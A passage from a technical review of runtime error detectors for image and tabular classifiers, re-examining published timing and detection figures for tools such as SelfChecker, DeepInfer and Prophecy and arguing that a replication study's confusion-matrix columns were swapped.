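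Evaluators also have to state whether a timing includes the classifier's own pass. In the table above, the detector accounts for 96% to 97% of the total, so including the classifier would hardly matter. If a detector takes a tenth as long as the classifier, including the classifier would multiply the reported time by 11. It can also be unclear which of the detector's own steps to count. Dissector's original timing covered only its final validity check, while Xiao and colleagues also counted the time Dissector's extra classifiers take to compute the class probabilities that the check needs.

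A detector that uses only the input image can run in parallel with the classifier on separate hardware, and it adds delay only if it finishes after the classifier does. A detector that uses the last layer's features has to wait for the classifier to compute them.

Even a carefully defined measurement can omit costs that a user would notice. Stammler and colleagues counted only GPU time, which excludes disk access and all CPU work. They processed inputs one at a time because batching is uncommon on the mobile hardware they had in mind. Their figures are useful for comparing calculations, but they don't measure the delay of a complete system.

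### DeepInfer's "0.22 sec"

The abstract of the DeepInfer paper gives its average runtime overhead as "0.22 sec for all the unseen datasets". The timings behind this figure show that it isn't a number of seconds. Ahmed and colleagues report these averages per model, with each detector checking a whole test set:

| Dataset | Models | Training the classifier | DeepInfer | SelfChecker | DeepInfer ÷ training | SelfChecker ÷ DeepInfer |
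|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima Diabetes | 4 | 8.88 s | 0.66 s | 3.65 s | 0.07 | 5.53 |
| House Price | 4 | 10.15 s | 0.88 s | 3.66 s | 0.09 | 4.16 |
| Bank Customer | 12 | 15.67 s | 3.46 s | 5.73 s | 0.22 | 1.66 |
| German Credit | 9 | 5.74 s | 2.00 s | 3.61 s | 0.35 | 1.81 |

The ratios to training time match the "runtime overhead" that they publish for each dataset. Averaging them over the 29 models gives

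(4 × 0.07 + 4 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.22 + 9 × 0.35) / 29 = 6.43 / 29 = 0.22

The published figure of 0.22 means that checking a test set took 22% as long as training the classifier. The average in seconds was 65.7 / 29, or about 2.3, which is about ten times the published figure.

The ratio of checking time to training time is a poor measure of overhead in deployment. If developers trained the classifiers for twice as long, the ratio would halve, although each check would take as long as before. The classifier's prediction time would be a better denominator.

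Dividing the runtime by the number of inputs doesn't reliably estimate the delay per input either. It gives 4.3 ms for Pima Diabetes, 1.6 ms for Bank Customer and 10 ms for German Credit. But DeepInfer's time per feature was similar on all four datasets (0.08 to 0.12 seconds), and Bank Customer has 14 times as many test inputs as Pima Diabetes. This would happen if the program processed each feature as a whole column, with a large fixed overhead per column. A single input might then take almost as long as the whole test set. Only a test with one input at a time could show whether it does.

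### How to average a speed ratio

Ahmed and colleagues also report that DeepInfer is 3.27 times faster than SelfChecker. The mean of the four ratios in the last column is close to that:

(5.53 + 4.16 + 1.66 + 1.81) / 4 = 3.29

Adding up the time for all 29 models gives a much smaller advantage:

(4 × 3.65 + 4 × 3.66 + 12 × 5.73 + 9 × 3.61) / (4 × 0.66 + 4 × 0.88 + 12 × 3.46 + 9 × 2.00) = 130.5 / 65.7 = 2.0

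SelfChecker crashed on five of the Bank Customer models. If its Bank Customer average covers only the other seven, excluding those five for both tools gives 2.1.

The mean of ratios is higher because it gives each dataset the same weight, including the two small ones on which DeepInfer had its largest lead. It also depends on which tool's time is the numerator. The mean of DeepInfer's time divided by SelfChecker's is 0.39, which would make DeepInfer 2.5 times as fast. In an extreme case, where tool A takes 1 second on one dataset and 10 on another and tool B takes 10 and 1, the mean ratio is 5.05 whichever tool's time is the numerator, so either tool can be reported as 5.05 times as fast as the other.

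Total time is the right summary when the mix of tests resembles the intended workload. When it doesn't, the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of four ratios) at least gives the same speed ratio, 2.9 here, whichever detector is the baseline. Neither summary corrects for timings that mix offline and runtime work. Ahmed and colleagues attribute SelfChecker's slowness partly to its work on training data and layer combinations, which belongs to the offline phase, so its times may include some offline work.

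### The re-run's times for one image

Pinconschi and colleagues timed the offline and run-time phases separately on one server. For CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, the results were:

| Tool | Offline phase | Run-time phase | Run time per image | Peak memory, offline | Peak memory, run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,931 s | 1,353 s | 135 ms | 39.9 GiB | 7.2 GiB |
| DeepInfer | 56 s | 29 s | 2.9 ms | 28.5 GiB | 28.5 GiB |
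| Prophecy | 118 s | 26 s | 2.6 ms | 4.1 GiB | 2.0 GiB |

SelfChecker took about 50 times as long per image as the other two detectors. Its offline and online phases took 55 minutes in total. The text of the paper gives the total as 32.2 minutes, but that figure covers only the offline phase. The offline time matters less the longer the system runs. After about 14,000 images, SelfChecker's checks would have taken as long as its offline phase.

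The authors call SelfChecker the most resource-intensive tool overall, and it did use the most time and offline memory. At run time, however, DeepInfer needed 28.5 GiB of memory, four times as much as SelfChecker. DeepInfer's method stores only a set of limits, so most of that memory use probably comes from how the program handles the images and their inner-layer values, and a more careful implementation might need far less. Prophecy also reads inner layers, yet it used the least time and memory at run time, so monitoring a network's internals doesn't necessarily require much of either.

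The same study's timings on tabular data can't be converted to a time per input. DeepInfer took 2.67 seconds for the 77 Pima Diabetes inputs and 2.63 seconds for the 1,058 Bank Customer inputs. The total hardly changed with 14 times as many inputs, so nearly all of it must be fixed, presumably spent starting the program and loading its libraries and the model. Dividing by the number of inputs therefore gives very different figures, 35 ms for Pima Diabetes and 2.5 ms for Bank Customer. Between the same two datasets, Prophecy's time rose only from 3.02 to 3.49 seconds, and SelfChecker's from 3.17 to 4.44.

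A start-up time of around 3 seconds would be about a tenth of DeepInfer's and Prophecy's running time on CIFAR-10 and almost none of SelfChecker's. Start-up time therefore hides differences between tools when the test is small. On the tabular data, SelfChecker took between 1.2 and 1.7 times as long as DeepInfer, compared with 47 times on CIFAR-10. Evaluators can remove start-up time by timing each tool on two test sets of different sizes from the same data and dividing the extra time by the number of extra inputs.

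### SelfChecker, dropout and CANARY

SelfChecker's original evaluation gives times per input that include the classifier's own pass. Xiao and colleagues averaged them over the datasets they used with each network:

| Network | ConfidNet | SelfOracle | SelfChecker | Dissector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0.98 ms | 0.96 ms | 26.47 ms | 29.74 ms |
| VGG-16 | 1.02 ms | 1.35 ms | 35.83 ms | 58.34 ms |
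| ResNet-20 | 1.36 ms | 1.79 ms | 42.63 ms | 63.33 ms |

Xiao and colleagues measured SelfChecker's time on ConvNet at 26 ms, about a fifth of the 135 ms that Pinconschi and colleagues measured when they re-ran it on the same network. Xiao and colleagues used a fast desktop processor and a GPU, while the re-run's published specification lists a slower server processor and no GPU. Pinconschi and colleagues had also modified the code. It is unclear whether the hardware or the code changes caused the gap, but its size shows that comparing one tool's time from one paper with another tool's time from the other would be risky.

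Checking the classes in parallel, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, could at best divide SelfChecker's delay by the number of classes. With ten classes, ConvNet's 26 ms would fall to about 2.6 ms. The total computation would stay the same, so this works only if ten processor cores are free.

Monte Carlo dropout wasn't in that comparison, but ConfidNet's times allow a rough estimate. ConfidNet runs two networks, so one pass takes about 0.5 to 0.7 ms if they are equally fast. Running fifty dropout passes one after another would take 25 to 34 ms, close to SelfChecker's range. Sending 50 copies of the image through the network as a single batch could cut the delay considerably on a GPU.

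Shin and Kim report times in a very different range for CANARY, which adds about 50 microseconds (0.05 ms) to a single query on an RTX 4080 GPU and under 2 microseconds per query in batches. The arithmetic per image is the same either way, so most of the 50 microseconds must be the fixed overhead of each call. The reported times cover only what CANARY adds, because it reuses features that the classifier has already computed. Comparing them with SelfChecker's figures would require adding the time for the classifier's pass.

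CANARY's main overhead is memory, at 0.6 GB for ImageNet. It stores 256 numbers for each of the roughly 1.3 million training images that the classifier got right, so the 0.6 GB figure seems to be based on two bytes per number. At the more usual four bytes, it would be about 1.2 GB. Either amount fits easily on a server but may not fit on a small embedded device.

### Plotting detection against delay

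Evaluators can compare detectors simply by plotting each one as a point, with delay on the horizontal axis and detection on the vertical. The delay axis should be logarithmic when, as here, the slowest detector takes nearly 50 times as long as the fastest. For the vertical axis, evaluators can set all the detectors to the same false alarm rate and compare recall, or combine missed errors and false alarms into one score.

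The counts below come from the published rates for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where it misclassified 792 of 10,000 images. The last column weights each missed error as 10 and each false alarm as 1. The delays are ResNet-20's averages from the table above.

| Detector | Delay | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 7,920 |
| ConfidNet | 1.36 ms | 395 | 95 | 4,065 |
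| SelfOracle | 1.79 ms | 56 | 365 | 7,725 |
| SelfChecker | 42.63 ms | 413 | 59 | 3,849 |
| Dissector | 63.33 ms | 380 | 454 | 4,574 |

A detector is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. ConfidNet dominates SelfOracle because it is faster, catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms. ConfidNet and SelfChecker both dominate Dissector. A dominated detector is never the better choice for this task, regardless of the deadline or how serious an error would be, so only ConfidNet and SelfChecker remain.

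SelfChecker catches 18 more errors than ConfidNet and raises 36 fewer false alarms. It takes about 41 ms more per image, or nearly seven minutes more for the whole test set. ConfidNet achieves 95% of SelfChecker's cost reduction in about a thirtieth of the time. On VGG-16, SelfChecker has a larger lead, catching 48 more errors and raising 172 fewer false alarms.

A detector that dominates another on one dataset may not do so on a different one. On Fashion-MNIST, Dissector caught more errors than SelfChecker on all three networks but raised four to eight times as many false alarms, so a user who cares mainly about recall might keep it. The comparison also lacks the most useful reference point, MSP, which takes almost no extra time. If MSP did as well as ConfidNet, any extra time spent running ConfidNet would be wasted.

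Of the undominated detectors, only those that meet the application's deadline can be used. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms for each frame. SelfChecker meets that limit on ConvNet, with 7 ms left for the computer's other work, but not on VGG-16 or ResNet-20. At 42.63 ms per frame, a system that checks frames one after another falls 9.3 ms further behind with each frame and is almost a second late after 100 frames. It would have to skip frames or use ConfidNet.

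The deadline should cover the whole time until the system can respond. In the driving tests by Xiao and colleagues, SelfChecker took 63 to 68 ms and SelfOracle 43 to 46 ms, because each had to analyze 32 frames before it could raise an alarm. If a car had to wait for 32 new frames, collecting them at 30 frames a second would take more than a second, far longer than the analysis. Ahmed and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the need to brake became clear only 1.3 seconds before impact.

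A system could also run the fast detector on every input and the slow one only on doubtful cases. If ConfidNet passed the least trusted tenth of images to SelfChecker, the average delay on ResNet-20 would be about 1.36 + 0.1 × 42.63 = 5.6 ms. The worst case would still be 44 ms, so this saves computation but doesn't help with a strict deadline. SelfChecker would also miss any errors that ConfidNet ranked as trustworthy.

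### Would a better classifier be a better use of the time?

By the estimate from ConfidNet's times, SelfChecker's delay is equivalent to 50 to 70 passes of the classifier it checks. A developer could spend that time on a more accurate classifier instead. The results that Xiao and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 allow a direct comparison:

| System | Delay | Errors missed | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
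| ConvNet alone | about 0.5 ms | 1,955 | 0 |
| ConvNet with SelfChecker | 26.5 ms | 745 | 1,374 |
| VGG-16 alone | about 0.5 ms | 783 | 0 |
| VGG-16 with ConfidNet | 1.0 ms | 445 | 617 |
| VGG-16 with SelfChecker | 35.8 ms | 397 | 493 |

Switching from ConvNet to VGG-16 removed almost as many errors as SelfChecker detected, without raising any alarms. Adding ConfidNet to VGG-16 then left far fewer errors undetected than ConvNet with SelfChecker, in about a twenty-sixth of the time. The switch seems to add almost no runtime here because a GPU runs both networks quickly, but the larger network could take much longer on a small embedded processor.

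Shin and Kim's results on altered and unusual versions of ImageNet images support the same conclusion. With MSP as the confidence score, AUGRC (lower is better) was 0.155 for the network EfficientNet-B4 and 0.096 for ConvNeXt-B. Adding CANARY to EfficientNet-B4 lowered its AUGRC only to 0.153. ConvNeXt-B is a larger network, so the two options don't use equal computation, and CANARY's 50 microseconds is little added time even for its modest gain. A developer can also add CANARY to ConvNeXt-B, which gave 0.095.

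A slow detector can even make the system perform worse. In the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, the three detectors took 25 to 35 times as long as the classifier. On ordinary traffic-sign images, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, and adding a detector lowered the system's MCC to between 0.50 and 0.64 because false alarms canceled correct outputs. Those detectors are designed to detect unfamiliar images rather than errors, so they could help little on familiar ones, but a deployed system would process mostly familiar images.

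These arguments don't apply when the classifier is fixed, for instance because a supplier provides it or a regulator has certified it. Improving the classifier also helps only up to a point, and any errors it still makes need a detector.

The case for ensembles is less certain, partly because none of these timing studies includes one. Five networks of the kind Xiao and colleagues used would take roughly 2.5 to 3.4 ms to run one after another, about a tenth of SelfChecker's time, and averaging their outputs can improve both accuracy and the confidence score. But in the mass-spectrometry study by Jürgens and colleagues, the score that needs five networks was only slightly better than MSP. A fair test would set a time limit, say 35 ms on given hardware, and compare three systems that fit within it: a classifier with SelfChecker, the most accurate single network, and an ensemble with as many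 members as possible. The last two would use MSP to raise alarms, and the evaluators would compare the total harm from missed errors and false alarms on the same images.

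## What happened when the detectors were re-run on shared data?

SelfChecker's developers tested it on images and DeepInfer's developers tested theirs on tabular data, so readers can't compare the results directly. Pinconschi and colleagues ran both tools, along with Prophecy, on DeepInfer's 29 tabular networks and one CIFAR-10 network. They ranked DeepInfer first on the tabular data, but their printed tables are inconsistent with one another. Under the most plausible correction, DeepInfer does no better than chance on that data.

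### TrustBench, TrustDNN and the test data

The study covered tools that analyze the inner workings of a trained network and have public code. It excluded methods that earlier work had criticized, including TrustScore, ConfidNet, Dissector, SelfOracle and scores based on the class probabilities. SelfChecker and DeepInfer remained, and Pinconschi and colleagues added Prophecy, which two of them had helped develop.

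Pinconschi and colleagues also wrote two programs. TrustBench downloads datasets, splits them, and stores the data, the networks and the networks' predictions in a standard layout. TrustDNN then runs each detector as a plug-in that writes its verdicts to a file, and scores them afterwards. Separate scoring matters because the original tools computed their metrics in different ways. SelfChecker was an exception, because its detection and scoring code were so entangled that the researchers couldn't extract a verdict for each input and had only overall counts.

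DeepInfer's public files contained test data but no training or validation data. Pinconschi and colleagues therefore obtained the full datasets and split them again, with 80% for training the detectors and 10% each for validation and testing. The new test sets had 1,058 inputs for Bank Customer, 100 for German Credit, 146 for House Price and 77 for Pima Diabetes. The networks were already trained, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far the networks' training data overlapped with the new split, so the networks may have been trained on some of the test inputs.

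The new data preparation also changed the accuracy of some networks. The House Price network HP1 was right on 50% of DeepInfer's original test inputs and 85% of the new ones. Accuracy fell from 99% to 67% for all nine German Credit networks. Gaps this large can't come from chance in which rows were drawn, so the two versions of the data must differ in some other way, perhaps in how the features were scaled.

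### What reproduced on the original data

SelfChecker's result on CIFAR-10 reproduced almost exactly. In the re-run, it caught 1,251 errors and raised 239 false alarms, giving an F1 of 72.6%, compared with the 73% that Xiao and colleagues had published. Of their ten combinations of network and dataset, this was the only one whose public files included a trained model.

The re-run reproduced only some of DeepInfer's results. The DeepInfer paper reports verdicts and violated limits for each model in one table, and recall and F1 in another. For the first table, the re-run matched every number for the eight Pima Diabetes and House Price models, but not for the other 21 models. The German Credit scripts loaded stored values from a file instead of computing them. DeepInfer's developers said they did this because the results varied randomly, but Pinconschi and colleagues saw no such variation. The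 Bank Customer scripts were missing a branch of the code, and even the number of classifier errors differed.

BM1's published accuracy (81.10%) did not match its published counts (1,072 right answers out of 2,116). In the re-run, the network was right 1,713 times, or 81%, so the published accuracy was about right and the counts were wrong.

Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing the recall and F1 table. Two of its columns seemed to be reversed, and two of the trained networks (BM3 and BM11) were swapped between folders. Some scripts also read results from files whose origin was unclear until DeepInfer's developers explained how to produce them by changing hard-coded settings in other scripts. The re-run produced 45 alarms on PD1, but the table lists only 2, so the published recall of 0.99 for that model is probably wrong.

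### Running each tool on the other's data

Neither SelfChecker nor DeepInfer ran on the other's data without changes. DeepInfer stopped with a matrix dimension mismatch error when given images, and it couldn't process softmax or activation functions stored as separate layers. The modified DeepInfer works from an inner layer, so it differs substantially from the detector Ahmed and colleagues proposed.

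SelfChecker failed on tabular data while estimating densities. This step inverts a covariance matrix, which describes how the neurons' values vary together. The matrix has no inverse if, for example, two neurons always have the same value. Pinconschi and colleagues used regularization, a small adjustment that makes the matrix invertible, but they give its strength as 0.1 in one sentence and 0.01 in the next. A stronger adjustment smooths the densities more, so anyone repeating the test would need to know which value they used.

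Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without modification. Its results varied between runs because its decision trees involve random choices, so Pinconschi and colleagues fixed the random seed. This makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how much they depend on the seed.

### The published ranking

The main score was MCC, with errors as the positive class. Averaged over the 29 tabular models, the published MCC was 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.69 for SelfChecker, 0.63 for DeepInfer and 0.06 for Prophecy. Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that DeepInfer performed best on average.

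A simple check reveals the problem with these figures. True positives and false negatives must add up to the number of errors the classifier made, whichever detector was watching it. BM1 made 202 errors on its 1,058 test inputs, but the printed rows imply three other totals:

| Detector on BM1 | TP | FP | TN | FN | Errors implied (TP + FN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 597 | 151 | 259 | 51 | 648 |
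| Prophecy | 72 | 42 | 784 | 160 | 232 |
| SelfChecker | 538 | 444 | 76 | 0 | 538 |

In DeepInfer's row, TP and TN add up to 856, the number of outputs BM1 got right, and FP and FN add up to 202, the number it got wrong. The sums also match the model's correct and incorrect outputs in Prophecy's row (72 + 784 = 856 and 42 + 160 = 202) and in every other row for these two tools, including CIFAR-10.

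Swapping the TP and FP columns fixes all of these rows. DeepInfer then has 151 true positives and 51 false negatives on BM1, for a total of 202 errors, and the number of alarms stays at 748. A likely cause is a scoring program that labeled an alarm "true" when the classifier was right instead of when the detector was right, which would count false alarms as true positives.

MCC offers no protection against this mistake, because only two of the four cells trade places, not the two classes as a whole.

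### Detection scores with the columns swapped back

The following figures are a recalculation from the tables in the study's 2024 preprint, not results that Pinconschi and colleagues published. For DeepInfer on BM1, MCC becomes

(151 × 259 − 597 × 51) / √(748 × 202 × 856 × 310) = 8,662 / 200,237 = 0.04

instead of 0.59. Over all 29 tabular models, which made 3,603 errors and gave 10,885 correct outputs in total, the results are:

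| Detector | Published average MCC | Recalculated average MCC | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 | 1,681 (47%) | 5,177 (48%) |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1,711 (47%) | 1,806 (17%) |

DeepInfer raised an alarm on about the same share of errors as of correct outputs, as random alarms would. Its developers' own counts led to the same conclusion, despite different test data and a different number of alarms. DeepInfer's recalculated MCC never exceeds 0.13 and is above zero on only 11 of the 29 models, compared with 28 for Prophecy.

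Prophecy's totals are better than its typical performance because more than half of the errors it caught came from BM10 and BM11, two networks that were wrong about half the time. On the other 27 models, it caught only 32% of errors and raised alarms on 14% of correct outputs, which is still better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the order stays the same, but DeepInfer falls far behind SelfChecker:

| Detector | Errors caught, of 1,955 | False alarms, of 8,045 | Published MCC | Recalculated MCC |
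|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,244 | 207 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer, modified | 1,492 | 3,938 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 186 | 91 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

SelfChecker's row needs no correction, since 1,244 + 711 = 1,955. These counts come from a second run with a different choice of layers, so they differ slightly from the 1,251 errors caught in the reproduction. On images, DeepInfer caught somewhat more errors than SelfChecker but raised 19 times as many false alarms, flagging nearly half of all correct outputs. Pinconschi and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the two did equally well. Prophecy did better than its published score but still caught fewer than one error in ten. Training it on balanced data raises its recalculated MCC to 0.47.

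### Why random alarms could score 0.6

The swapped columns also explain why DeepInfer's published scores looked so consistent. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 inputs right, and a useless detector raises alarms on a random half of them. The alarms then fall on about 40 correct outputs and 10 errors, and the other half has the same mix. The proper MCC is 0. With TP and FP swapped, it is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.60

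In general, random alarms on half the inputs get a swapped MCC equal to the classifier's accuracy minus its error rate. DeepInfer's published scores are close to that difference wherever it raised alarms on about half the inputs:

| Classifier | Accuracy minus error rate | DeepInfer's published MCC | Recalculated MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| BM10 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
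| BM12 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| HP4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

The published column therefore mostly measures how accurate the classifier was. Pinconschi and colleagues noticed that DeepInfer did especially poorly on BM10 and BM11, the two Bank Customer networks that were wrong more often than right.

The mistake also favored detectors that raise more alarms. In the example above, random alarms on a tenth of the inputs would get a swapped MCC of 0.41 instead of 0.60. DeepInfer raised alarms on 47% of the tabular inputs and Prophecy on 24%, which helps explain why DeepInfer scored higher.

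### SelfChecker's tabular results can't be repaired

SelfChecker's tabular rows have a different fault. They imply the same number of errors for every network on a given dataset: 538 for Bank Customer, 33 for German Credit, 72 for House Price and 32 for Pima Diabetes. But ten of the twelve Bank Customer networks made between 189 and 212 errors. Swapping columns doesn't fix this, since BM1 would then have 444 errors.

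The most likely explanation is that the program misread the classifiers' answers. A common way to find a network's predicted class is to take the position of its largest output. Many of these networks have only one output, so that position is always the first, and the program would record class 0 for every input. It would then count every test input from class 1 as an error, which would explain why the number of errors is the same for every network tested on that dataset.

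If this explanation is right, both the error counts and SelfChecker's alarms are wrong. SelfChecker raises an alarm when a network's layers disagree with its output, so misreading the output leads to the wrong verdict. Nobody can recover the true verdicts from the totals, and the published average of 0.33 has no clear meaning.

In 13 of the 29 rows, SelfChecker's implied error count matches the classifier's real one. These are the nine German Credit networks, BM10, BM11, HP3 and PD2. On these rows, SelfChecker's average MCC is 0.24. With the columns swapped back, Prophecy's is 0.25 and DeepInfer's is −0.11. But the counts may match only because these networks really do give the same answer to every input. The nine German Credit networks range from 171 to 4,257 trainable parameters, yet each made 33 errors. Finding the errors of a network that always gives the same answer means classifying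 the inputs from scratch, so these 13 rows are weak evidence of how well the detectors find a working classifier's errors.

The faults don't affect the study's practical finding that DeepInfer and SelfChecker, unlike Prophecy, were hard to run outside their original settings. They also don't affect the timings, which don't depend on the confusion matrices. But the ranking on tabular data isn't supported, because DeepInfer's lead came from the swapped columns and SelfChecker's place is unknown.

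### What later releases changed

Later releases show no sign that the detection scores were corrected. The only changes listed in the replication package released in July 2024, *trustdnn/issta2024*, are a new title and an updated link. An earlier archive, *Artifacts and Results from the TrustDNN Replication Package for ISSTA2024 submission* (2024), holds a file of detection scores and the output of each tool for each model. Anyone could use those outputs and the classifiers' predictions to test whether the columns were swapped.

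Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a newer version of that tool and cite the 2024 study as an example of runtime monitoring. They report faster checks but no new detection scores for the shared classifiers. They also tried the tool on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, which they used to tell cars from trucks. They took 400 images that CLIP labeled correctly and 97 that it mislabeled, and used some of them to find rules for recognizing errors.

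Going by their published percentages, the rule they list for errors caught 21 of 48 errors in the training images with no false alarms. On new images, it caught 4 of 49 and raised 7 false alarms. About 36% of its alarms were right, which is hardly better than guessing, because the classifier got 33% of the new images wrong. With 263,168 neuron values per image and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit the training images by chance.

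### Checks that would have caught the mistakes

The most useful safeguard is one shared error file for each classifier. For every test input, it would list an identifier, the true class, the predicted class and whether the prediction was right. Each detector would add only a column of alarms, and a single program would count the true and false positives and negatives. TrustBench already stores the networks' predictions, and TrustDNN collects verdicts from two of the three detectors, so most of the data for such a file already existed.

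The scoring program should then stop if any of these totals disagree:

- TP + FN must equal the classifier's errors.
- FP + TN must equal its correct outputs.
- TP + FP must equal the number of alarms.

The swapped columns pass the check on alarms but fail the other two. SelfChecker's Bank Customer rows fail the check on errors for ten of the twelve networks. But matching totals aren't enough, because two tools can count the same number of errors on different inputs. Each detector should also record the class it read as the classifier's prediction for each input. Comparing those classes with the shared file, line by line, would show whether a program had read every prediction as class 0.

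Evaluators can also test the scoring program on artificial detectors whose correct scores are known. A detector that reads the shared file and raises an alarm on exactly the errors must get an MCC of 1. On BM1, the faulty scoring would have given it 202 false positives and no true positives. A detector that raises alarms on a random half of the inputs should score about 0, but the faulty scoring would have given it about 0.62 on BM1, higher than DeepInfer's published 0.59.

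## Does the best detector stay best on other architectures?

Pinconschi and colleagues tested their detectors on a single image network, so their results can't show whether SelfChecker would also come first on a different one. In larger studies, the order of detectors often changed from one network to the next. Even MSP ranked errors well on some networks and very poorly on others.

### Fewer errors, but different ones

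Changing the architecture, like retraining, changes the set of errors to detect, so recall can change even if the detector doesn't. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images wrong. Sixty are blurry and have a low MSP, while the other 40 are clear and have a high MSP. A threshold on MSP catches the 60 blurry ones, so recall is 60%. A better classifier then gets 50 of the blurry images right, with everything else unchanged. The same threshold now catches 10 of the 50 remaining errors. Recall falls to 20% because the classifier improved, even though the detector misses the same 40 errors as before.

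Training can change a network's confidence scores even when the architecture stays the same. Shin and Kim used two versions of the image transformer ViT-B/16 that differ only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training. On ordinary ImageNet images, the first had 84.5% accuracy and an MSP AUROC of 0.878. The second had higher accuracy, 85.1%, but a lower AUROC, 0.865. Combining error rate and AUROC gives an AUGRC of 0.0280 for the first and 0.0282 for the second, so the second version's higher accuracy almost offsets its lower AUROC.

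### What 523 classifiers showed about training

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured how well MSP separates errors from correct predictions on 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. (An earlier version, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), covered 484.) AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The detector was always MSP, so these differences came from the classifiers.

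Overall, accuracy hardly predicted AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.03 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Within a family of similar networks the relation was often strong, but its direction varied. Larger and more accurate networks had a higher AUROC in the DLA family and a lower one in the XCiT family. Galil and colleagues cite the 0.03 against the objection that AUROC favors inaccurate classifiers. It shows that AUROC doesn't favor them in general, but because the trend differs between families, accuracy could still explain the difference in AUROC between two particular networks.

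To find out which training choices matter, they compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and training except for one choice:

- Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's probabilities, almost always raised AUROC and had the largest median benefit. It helped even when the imitated network ranked its own errors poorly.
- Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images, tended to lower AUROC when it was the only change.
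- Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, usually raised AUROC but lowered it for some networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes consistently lowered AUROC.

The dropout runs used entropy as the score, while the single-pass runs used MSP. Entropy can rank errors worse than MSP even without dropout, so some of the loss may come from the change of score.

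Matched pairs rule out architecture as an explanation, but distillation and pretraining can still change which images a network gets wrong. The results therefore show how a training choice affects the classifier and MSP together, and another detector might respond differently.

The best networks in the survey were all vision transformers (ViTs), but other ViTs with different training did much worse. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because some of the ViTs that ranked errors very well weren't pretrained. Galil and colleagues looked through the training settings and found no clear cause.

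They also found that the more accurate network can be the worse choice for a user with a strict accuracy requirement. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, was more accurate overall than the transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But with MSP as the confidence score, EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach 95% accuracy on its accepted outputs at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

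### Repairing the confidence score

EfficientNet-V2-XL's poor error detection came from its maximum softmax probability (MSP), and applying a different formula to the same logits fixed it. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tried more than 20 such formulas on 84 ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. They tuned the formulas on 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, tested them on the other 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits.

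Their most successful score, MaxLogit-pNorm, subtracts the average logit from every logit, divides the results by their p-norm, and takes the largest. The p-norm of v₁ … v_C is

(|v₁|^p + … + |v_C|^p)^(1/p)

Suppose there are five classes and p is 4. After subtracting the average, one image has logits of 6, 1, −1, −2 and −4, and another has 6, 5, −3, −4 and −4. Dividing the largest logit, 6 in both cases, by the norms of 6.29 and 7.08 gives scores of 0.95 and 0.85. The second image scores lower mainly because its second-largest logit is close to its largest. Only p needs tuning, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to get nearly the best result on ImageNet.

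The results below are for EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16, an older and less accurate network. The measure is rescaled AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for accurate probabilities | 0.351 | 0.185 |
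| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

MaxLogit-pNorm was the best score on EfficientNet-V2-XL, where its figure was about 62% lower than MSP's. On VGG16 it was worse than MSP, and no other score beat MSP by more than a negligible amount. Benchmarks that each used only one of these networks would therefore have had different winners.

The repair also changed the comparison between networks. ViT-B/32-SAM could accept 36% of images while keeping the error rate among accepted outputs at 2%. EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't meet this limit at any coverage with MSP, but it could accept 55% of images with the tuned score. A user who compared the two networks by MSP alone would have rejected the one that could accept more images.

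Of the 84 classifiers, 58 clearly benefited from the tuned scores. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping MSP for the other 26, and the tuning images can be used to identify which group a network belongs to. After this step, the classifiers ranked almost identically by AURC and by accuracy. Part of that agreement arises because AURC improves when a classifier makes fewer errors. But the rescaled measure also tended to be better for more accurate networks, which suggests that the errors of better classifiers aren't generally harder to detect.

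The networks that needed repair tended to be underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspect, but haven't confirmed, that two common training techniques are responsible. Label smoothing trains a network to give every wrong class a little probability, and mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. With 1,000 classes, small probabilities on hundreds of implausible classes can add up and lower MSP for reasons unrelated to the chance of an error. The gap between the top two logits doesn't depend on those classes, and a temperature below 1 reduces their influence. The survey by Galil and colleagues fits this explanation, since most networks whose AUROC improved with temperature scaling had a temperature below 1.

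### Can a temperature change the order?

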